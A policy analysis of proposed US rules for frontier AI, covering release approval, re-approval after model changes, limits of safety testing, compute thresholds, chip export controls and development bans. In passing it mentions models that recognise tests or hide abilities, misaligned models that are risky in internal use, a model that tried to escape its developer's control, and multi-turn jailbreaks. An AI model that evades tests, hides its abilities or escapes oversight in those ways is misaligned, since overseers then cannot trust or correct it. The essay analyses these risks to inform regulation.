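Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The best evidence for this comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but the main facts it reports don't depend on its politics. OpenAI planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group because the government asked it to. Altman publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI thus waited 12 days at the government's request and released the model broadly after the government agreed, which is how an approval rule works in practice.

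Still, the MONITOR Act would do more than formalise current practice. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, though it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The order against Anthropic came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, so it wasn't approval before release either. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August and kept it secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a standard for refusing approval. The MONITOR Act would also rely on independent testers, while the executive order relies on classified government tests.

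In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that provided for internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on AI has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company still decides what to do if an auditor finds that its model is dangerous.

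The MONITOR Act would therefore turn an informal practice into a legal duty. In June, House members of both parties asked what standards and evidence lay behind the export controls, according to Representative Liccardo's office. Five Democratic senators followed in August, as Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They asked what process the administration uses to restrict a model's development, release, export or continued use, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. A statute could address these questions by making its criteria public and giving companies a right of appeal.

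A statute could also make it legally harder than it is now for the government to block a dangerous release. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn would do this.

### What counts as release

A rule that doesn't define "release" leaves companies and courts to argue about whether the word means giving access to staff, selected partners, paying customers or anyone who wants to download the weights.

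The executive order gives the government access to a model before the first trusted partners receive it, which is earlier than public launch. This is sensible, because each partner adds people who could misuse the model or let it leak. But partners are often the people who most need early access, as the defenders who received Mythos 5 did. Two stages of approval would therefore work better than one. The first would be a quick check of the partners' security and the number of users. The second would examine the model's abilities in depth before public release. The rule would also have to let developers give models to their testers without approval, since the review could not begin otherwise.

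Publishing a model's weights should require separate approval, even if the developer already has approval for closed access, because people who download the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would at least count open-source release as deployment.

Internal use is the hardest thing to cover. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Of the bills now before Congress, the SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before internal deployment. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, would require a review before release or deployment, but a court might well decide that use by a company's own engineers is neither.

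Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a strong reason for the rule to cover models used inside the company that developed them. It claims that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through the company's own use. If Anthropic is right, requiring approval only before public release would miss most of the danger from misalignment, though it would still cover most of the danger from misuse by customers.

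Requiring approval for internal use would slow a laboratory's work more than requiring it for release, though. A laboratory may produce many experimental versions in a week, and a 30-day wait for each would stop its research. Approval would be needed much less often if it were required only before a model is allowed to do certain things inside the company, such as changing production code.

### Which changes need a new approval

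Developers can change a model after it is approved, and users can make some changes themselves. The American AI Security Act would rightly require a new review after "substantial modifications", but much would depend on how that term is defined.

A developer could get round the rule by changing a model in small steps. Suppose a change counts as substantial only if it raises the model's score on a hacking test by 10% or more, and the developer makes ten changes that each raise it by 3%. None of them needs approval, but 1.03^10 is about 1.34, so the final model scores about 34% higher than the version the NSA examined. The rule should therefore compare each new version with the last approved version, rather than with the one just before it.

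The opposite mistake is to require approval for every change. When Anthropic added the classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique, it changed how Fable 5 behaved for every customer. A rule that made it wait 60 days to install the classifier would have left customers with either the weaker safeguard or no model. Changes that only restrict a model should go ahead at once, with a notice to the authority. New approval makes sense when a developer:

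- trains the model substantially further;
- gives it new powers to act, such as running code on outside computers;
- removes or weakens a safeguard that the approval relied on;
- publishes the weights.

A company that builds a product on an approved model may connect the model to its own tools, possibly without the developer's knowledge. To address this, the authority could approve a model for a stated range of uses, which the developer would write into its contracts and enforce. Developers of open-weight models have no such control, so testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards and add whatever tools they like.

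### What a test can show

A decision to refuse release can rest on firmer evidence than a decision to approve it. Testers can show that a model is able to write a working attack by getting it to write one, but if they fail, they have shown only that their methods did not work in the time they had.

Passing every test only puts an upper bound on how often a model fails. If a model passes n independent test requests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, that is 0.03%, so a service that handles 100 million similar requests a day could fail up to 30,000 times daily. This bound holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers deliberately send requests that differ from the tests.

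Many tests also use single questions. An Anthropic research post from November 2026 warned that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may fail by the fifth. Results can also change with details such as whether a question is multiple-choice. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's conclusion that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, models that use outside tools and remember long conversations add risks that a fixed list of questions misses. One limitation listed in Anthropic's Risk Report is that models may have more hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

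Testing can itself be dangerous, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. An approval rule would lead to more risky tests, at more organisations, so it would have to set containment standards for testers as well as developers.

Requiring approval before release can still help, because testers can measure known dangers such as hacking fairly well, and developers who expect a test have a reason to fix obvious faults first. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and wants Congress to pair it with reports of harm afterwards, according to Biometric Update. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for annual updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents.

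### How far outsiders can confirm that a model is safe

Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show what an outside examiner can and can't establish. Both were published by METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low.

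They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. An approval on these grounds would be reasonable for the models of July 2026, but it would be little evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe, because each new model would have to be safe for some other reason.

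Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and minor points but none of their conclusions. An approval system can't depend on applicants behaving this well, so the law would have to give the examiner the right to publish, with exceptions only for real secrets.

METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But it found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of this danger. An examiner that saw only the company's summary might easily have missed that.

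METR published this second review on 5 November. It assessed the risks as they stood 113 days earlier. METR had no legal deadline and might have worked faster with one. But a thorough outside review may not fit into the American AI Security Act's 30 or 60 days, especially if the examiner has to learn a new company's systems first. Permanent access would help, because examiners who already work inside a company would know its systems before each new model arrived. Schiff backed independent monitors of this kind in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

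### The comparison with drugs

People who favour approval rules often point to the FDA, which has kept many harmful drugs off the American market. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a major history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

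One objection to requiring approval is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule in a fixed dose, so patients take what was tested in the trial, whereas a model changes with every round of training and every new tool. The best reply comes from the FDA's rules for medical devices. Since 2022, Congress has let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that the maker can update its software within agreed limits. An AI authority could likewise approve a plan for changes that wouldn't need a new approval.

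Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial counts known outcomes, such as deaths and liver damage, in patients who resemble future patients. Nobody can run such a trial for a model that might help cause a pandemic, or list every outcome it would need to count. This is a serious objection to any claim that a model is safe in general. It is a much weaker objection to an approval rule that covers only dangers testers already know how to measure, and the American AI Security Act is closer to that kind of rule.

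AI can also harm people who never used the model. The FDA mostly weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the same patient, who can read the label and refuse the drug. Someone whose hospital is taken offline by a cyberattack using AI never had that choice. The FDA's method is therefore a poor guide for AI, but the case for requiring approval before release is stronger, because users have little reason to care about risks to strangers. Aircraft approval may be a better guide, since a falling aircraft can also kill people on the ground.

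Their fourth reason is that many parties share the work. One company trains the model, another hosts it, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the product. A drug company, by contrast, controls most of the equivalent steps or contracts for them under FDA rules. The law could make each party responsible for the changes it makes, but the authority would then have to supervise thousands of companies instead of about a dozen.

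Carpenter and Ezell remained open to approval but recommended learning from other kinds of regulation and from better tests before building a full system. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill takes roughly this approach by requiring testing first and leaving the decision on licences for later. The approach's weakness is that it takes time, and in 2026 models gained dangerous abilities faster than Congress passed laws.

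A drug company needs the FDA's clearance before it can test a new drug on people, and its approval before it can sell the drug. The first requirement transfers well to AI, but a release-only rule leaves it out, so an AI company could use an unapproved model however it liked as long as it didn't sell it.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American authority can refuse approval to any company that wants American customers, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that runs a paid service in the United States could lose its customers there if it were refused. But a developer that releases its weights on a website in China may have no office or customers in the United States, and so no reason to apply.

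For a foreign open-weight model, the rule could cover the companies that bring it into the United States. Several cloud providers usually sell access to a new open-weight model within days, and the law could treat the first to do so as an importer that has to get approval. This would keep an unapproved model out of most American products, but it would not stop a person from downloading the file and running it at home or on a rented machine abroad. A threshold based on training compute is also hard to apply to foreign models, because the developer may not publish the figure and a host can't work it out exactly from the weights.

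Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, is much narrower. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This would protect government systems but would not restrict the rest of the market.

A rule that applied only to American closed models could do some harm. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in December 2026. A 60-day review would use up about two-thirds of that lead if open-weight developers didn't slow down as well. Some would, since they couldn't distil a model that was still under review. But long waits, like abrupt withdrawals, could push customers towards open-weight models. The delay is easiest to justify for models with a dangerous ability that no public model yet matches.

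### What happens to a refused model

A refused model, like a withdrawn one, stays on the company's servers unless the authority orders otherwise. The company could still use it to write code, help design a successor or produce training data for a smaller model that the company then submits for approval. The authority would need to ask every applicant whether it had used a refused model to make the new one, and to test the new one for the same faults.

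The review can also make a model easier to steal, because testers who take away a copy of the weights give spies a second place to steal them from. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand the weights, and Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA full access, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Testing on the developer's own machines avoids the extra copy but lets the developer watch the tests. A sealed computer that neither side controls alone would be safer, though more work to set up. The executive order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders when developers share models with the government.

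A refusal should therefore come with an order about the weights. If the model failed because its filters were weak, it would be enough to require secure storage and let the developer keep working on the filters. If the model had tried to escape its developer's control, the authority might forbid the company to run it except under supervision, or require the company to delete it once investigators had finished. None of these orders would undo a theft that happened before the review, or anything the model did inside the company while the developer was preparing its application. To prevent those harms, a government has to act before the training run ends, when the developer still needs a very large number of chips.

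## What would controls on computing power have to cover?

A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which several American bills would start to apply, takes about 29,000 specialised chips 100 days. Running the finished model can take as few as eight chips. Limits on computing power can therefore do a lot to stop someone building a dangerous model, but very little to stop someone using a copy of it unless they also cover much smaller machines.

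### Why chips are a good place to intervene

Training an AI model requires data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers outside China use, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

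Large sites are also hard to hide. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 29,000 chips need about 41 megawatts, roughly what 33,000 American homes use. People notice such buildings, and American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

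A regulator can also calculate the size of a training run before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this appealed to lawmakers. Performance improves fairly predictably with compute and data, so the inputs give a rough idea of how big an advance to expect, and the few companies that can afford huge runs can also afford to comply. But this predictability applies to how well the model predicts text, and a particular ability, such as writing working attacks on software, can appear without warning.

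### Counting the operations

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token takes about four more, because the computer has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This gives the usual approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a large model, the numbers come out as follows:

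- With 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens, training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
- A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 in 100 days.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips for 100 days.

That rate is realistic for Nvidia's H200, which peaks at about 10^15 operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data.

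"Parameters" here means those the model uses for each token, which may be a small part of the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of 10^26. This puts one of the best open-weight models of 2025 far below the American thresholds and also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

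### Running a retained copy

Running a model skips the learning step, so it takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses all of its 10^12 parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, and the same chip can produce at most 4 × 10^14 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 200 tokens a second. Real speeds are often much lower because the chip must repeatedly fetch the weights from memory.

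No single chip can hold such a model. At one byte per parameter, the weights need a terabyte of memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs eight chips, which fit in one ordinary server. At the theoretical limit, that server would produce 1,600 tokens a second, or about 138 million a day. Compressed models need even less hardware.

A training threshold does not stop someone from using stolen weights, because the training run is already over and the thief does not need the 29,000 chips it required. Adapting the stolen model also takes little computing power. Further training on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 operations, which about 174 chips can perform in one day.

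Only controls on inference hardware could hinder someone running a stolen model. To stop a determined user of a stolen trillion-parameter model, a government would have to control individual servers, which means tracking almost every AI server sold and checking even very small customers of cloud companies. It would also have to deal with servers that people already own.

Less strict controls could still limit some harms. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had written 50 tokens a second with a model of this size, they would have needed 175 chips running at their theoretical top speed, or 875 running at a fifth of it. A rule that tracked anyone with 100 chips or more could therefore make it harder to run a large automated attack from a stolen copy, but it would not stop one person from asking the model how to make a pathogen.

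A shortage of chips would not stop a developer from running its own retained copy of a withdrawn model. The company has hundreds of thousands of chips for lawful work, and a withdrawn model running on eight of them would be hard to detect. A government would need records of which model each group of machines is running, and inspectors who could check those records.

### How a threshold wears away

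A threshold counts operations, but the danger comes from what the model can do, and the relation between the two changes as researchers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The rate is illustrative but plausible, since Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. After two years:

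- An ability that used to take 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25.
- A run of 10^26 operations achieves what would once have taken 9 × 10^26.

A developer could then reproduce the earlier model in the same 100 days with about 3,200 chips instead of 29,000, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 training operations would not apply to the new model. The EU's threshold would still cover it, but only for about another five weeks.

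DeepSeek's best model is far cheaper to use than Fable, but it did not necessarily take far less compute to train. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper, or because companies serve customers more efficiently or accept lower profits.

Cheaper chips let more developers reach a threshold set in operations, but they raise the number of operations needed to reach a threshold set in dollars. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, for example, has a $100 million test. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. At $1 an hour, it buys about 1.4 × 10^26. As compute gets cheaper, a model of a given size is therefore more likely to fall outside the bill, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security adjusts the definition.

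Laws that count only the compute used in pretraining miss the compute used for reinforcement learning afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. xAI described the reinforcement learning behind its model Grok 4, released in 2025, as comparable in scale to pretraining, so leaving it out could nearly halve the count. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, but Caputo doubts that this wording easily covers everything that makes reasoning models capable.

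Better drafting can fix most of that, but training thresholds would still exclude the compute a model uses while it answers. Models often do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. A million tokens of reasoning from the trillion-parameter model would take 2 × 10^18 operations, or 83 minutes on one chip at the theoretical limit. Developers have kept spending more on their largest training runs, so Caputo was too pessimistic in warning, when the returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to be diminishing, that regulation based on scale might become useless. But a model's training compute is a less complete guide to its abilities than it was in 2023.

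When a model is distilled from another, most of the compute behind its abilities went into training the other model. Suppose a developer uses a trillion-parameter model to generate 10^12 tokens, then trains a model with 10^11 parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 operations, and training on them takes 6 × 10^23. The total is less than 3% of 10^26 operations, even if the larger model took far more than 10^26 to train.

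A law could count a larger model's compute toward the total for a smaller model that copies it. But so much online text now comes from AI that nearly every new model learns something from an older one. The rule would therefore have to be limited to deliberate, large-scale copying, and it would work only if companies that copied in secret admitted it or were caught.

A developer can also spread a run over many sites, which defeats rules that apply to individual buildings. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would draw about 4 megawatts apiece and attract much less attention than one site drawing 41. The chips have to exchange updates during training, and distance slows this down, but researchers have found ways to exchange them less often. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations,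 1,700 times fewer than 10^26. A large company with fast private lines between its own data centres can do much larger runs this way. Reporting rules should therefore count all the computing power one customer uses, across all sites and providers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Caputo describes a broader system that the Biden administration announced in January 2025, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced no limits. Most other countries could import 50,000 advanced chips a year, or more if the buyers met strict security requirements. China and other adversaries could import practically none. The Trump administration dropped this system in May 2025.

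Even the limit of 50,000 chips was generous relative to a training threshold, because one developer with all of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released by a congressional committee chair and reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

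If Tencent had received its 150,000 chips and all were H200s, it could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. The strictness of export controls therefore depends on the officials who grant licences.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would be too few to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, while 140,000 would be enough for nearly five such runs at once.

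The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly enforcement can work. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether it was smuggling chips. *The New York Times*, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, reported that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

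A Chinese developer may not need to smuggle restricted chips, because it can rent them in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole. Lawmakers also want to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. An updated version of the Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them. House leaders of both parties have supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

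Export controls slow foreign developers, which can be valuable if a rival government would be careless with a dangerous model. They do nothing about a dangerous model that an American company trains in Texas. A government needs rules on domestic training to address that.

### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt so far to write such a threshold into American law. The July 2026 House of Representatives text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. The sponsors obviously meant 10^26 and should correct the text, although a court would read it that way anyway. Utah's failed AI bill, HB 286, also used a threshold of 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

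The bill counts the compute used for pretraining and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company could not avoid the threshold by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. The bill doesn't mention the compute used to train a model whose outputs the developer used for distillation.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* explains that the basic duties apply from the first day and have no minimum revenue. They therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale.

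Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may "increase" the threshold by regulation and must consider doing so at least once every two years, but nothing in the section lets the Under Secretary lower it. This is a weakness because the same section requires each threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce the same dangerous ability.

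There is a case for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Developers could plan around a number that officials cannot reduce, and smaller companies would not have to fear suddenly coming under the law. Training runs are growing, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more models, including harmless ones. Officials who could lower the threshold might be tempted to extend their own authority. Congress could still lower it through legislation.

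But Congress is slow, and too high a threshold would weaken the bill's emergency orders as well as its reporting duties, because the orders apply only to frontier models. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help someone make a pathogen, the Secretary could not use section 8 to stop it, however strong the evidence.

A better rule would use compute to choose which models to examine, then restrict models based on their abilities. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this. Under Article 51, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify a model by its abilities. The Commission must keep the criteria up to date. Congress could similarly let the Under Secretary add a model below the threshold after a test, with a right of appeal. That would protect small developers better than lowering the threshold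 for everyone.

Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The changes that Lau and colleagues and Broadband Breakfast describe concern state laws, incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build its successors, and none of these changes would let officials lower the threshold.

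According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would instead allow the government's testing centre to make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow or what goes into developing them. Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure, but capping it alone would not stop abilities from growing. At the illustrative threefold rate of algorithmic improvement, a developer that used the same 10^26 operations every year would make as much progress as if it had tripled its compute each year without better algorithms. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and at that rate the compute needed for a given ability would by then have fallen about fivefold.

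### Which tools exist

Any of these rules needs a way to find out who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

| Tool | What it can establish | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Makers have serial numbers and sales records, but no general register follows resales |
| Cloud and site reporting | Who uses large amounts of compute, and where | Providers already meter use for billing; US reporting duties are mostly proposals |
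| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia is starting to require them from some cloud providers abroad |
| On-chip mechanisms | Whether a chip has permission to run, or how much work it has done | Mostly at the research stage |
| Inspections | Whether chips and records match | Usable now, given staff and legal access |

A registry would be simple to start but hard to keep accurate. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but a customer can sell a server to a trader, who can sell it again. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang at the December hearing on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, and said afterwards that he had lied to Congress. A registry would require every owner to report resales, so officials would not have to rely on a seller's word and would have a last known owner for each missing chip.

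Cloud reporting is almost as easy, since providers have to count chip-hours to bill their customers. The records show how much compute a customer used but usually not whether it was training a model or running one. A government could require a report when a customer uses more than, say, a tenth of the compute of a threshold run within 100 days, which would take about 2,900 chips running continuously. Developers that own their data centres would have to report too, or the largest runs would be exempt.

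The United States has tried a reporting threshold for computing sites. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H200 chips. A site with 90,000 of them would not have had to report, though it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

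A 2026 bill has a more useful threshold, though its purpose is environmental. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report publicly each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 50 megawatts supports about 36,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in roughly 80 days. Because the bill counts connected facilities together, a company could not avoid reporting by dividing one campus into several buildings. But a yearly report could arrive long after a run had finished.

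Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that should never leave it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler could still steal the key or disconnect the chip, so a chip that stops replying should prompt an inspection. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't reveal that a developer in Shanghai was renting one in Malaysia.

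Mechanisms built into chips could do more. A chip might stop working unless its licence is renewed every month, keep a secure count of its operations, or block connections to more than a set number of other chips. A limit on connections would hinder large training runs without affecting small users. But the mechanisms would have to withstand tampering by owners, including governments, who can take the chips apart in their own laboratories. They would also work only on new chips, and the millions already in use could train models for years.

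Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company should have 20,000 chips and 5% of them are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. Inspectors have to choose the serial numbers on the spot and visit linked sites at the same time, or the company could move chips from one site to another. Finding out what the chips have computed is much harder than counting them, and requires logs that the company can't secretly edit.

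A practical system for enforcing a threshold on training could combine a registry, reports from cloud companies and site owners, and random inspections. None of these needs a new kind of chip. The Commerce Department's slow handling of Megaspeed suggests that staff and political will are scarcer than technology.

### Cost, concentration and privacy

The direct cost of reporting is small compared with that of a large training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million in computing alone, and the developer and the cloud company already keep most of the records. Export controls cost more, because chip makers lose sales and their foreign customers have a stronger reason to develop their own chips. If those chips become good enough, the controlling country loses its leverage as well as its sales. This is a serious argument against controls that last for many years,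 but a much weaker one against domestic reporting, which does not stop anyone from buying chips.

Critics also fear that licences for large runs will protect the companies that already dominate AI. A threshold of 10^26 operations affects only companies that can spend more than $100 million on a run, and they can afford lawyers. Lowering the threshold ninefold to keep up with two years of better algorithms would bring in runs costing about $15 million, which smaller companies and some public laboratories can afford. It would help to keep duties light near the threshold and add heavier ones only after a test finds a dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act already does something similar by adding duties for companies with more revenue and spending, and its top level covers roughly five companies.

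On-chip licences would also concentrate power, because whoever issued them could switch off a rival's or a foreign country's data centres. Governments would be reluctant to build systems for hospitals and banks on such chips. An independent body with published criteria would make abuse less likely, but the abrupt suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives foreign buyers reason to be wary.

The smaller the users the rules cover, the more privacy people lose. Requiring reports on customers who use 3,000 chips for three months would affect a few hundred organisations at most, and the reports need not describe their data or their work. Caputo counts keeping the burden off ordinary users as an advantage of the focus on large pretraining runs. Controls on inference hardware would lose that advantage, because to find a stolen model on a single server, officials would need to know about the machines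 of universities, hospitals and small businesses, and perhaps what they run on them. The loss of privacy would be enormous, and a thief with a few unregistered chips could still escape detection.

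## What would a ban on developing dangerous models have to cover?

A development ban forbids building a dangerous model, whether or not anyone plans to release it, whereas controls on computing power limit the means of building one. If the ban works, there are no weights for the developer to keep or for anyone else to steal. No country has enacted such a ban for frontier AI, but American lawmakers, campaigners and researchers have written several proposals, which differ considerably in how much development they would stop.

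### Three bans and a speed limit

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The ban would cover superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Some people who broke the law recklessly could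 go to prison for up to 20 years.

PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 operations to train, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would decide whether to approve large training runs.

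The most detailed text is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

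- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

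Instead of a ban, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the power that Hashim and colleagues described, to make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act's sponsors released the outline on 19 November 2026 and are still writing the bill.

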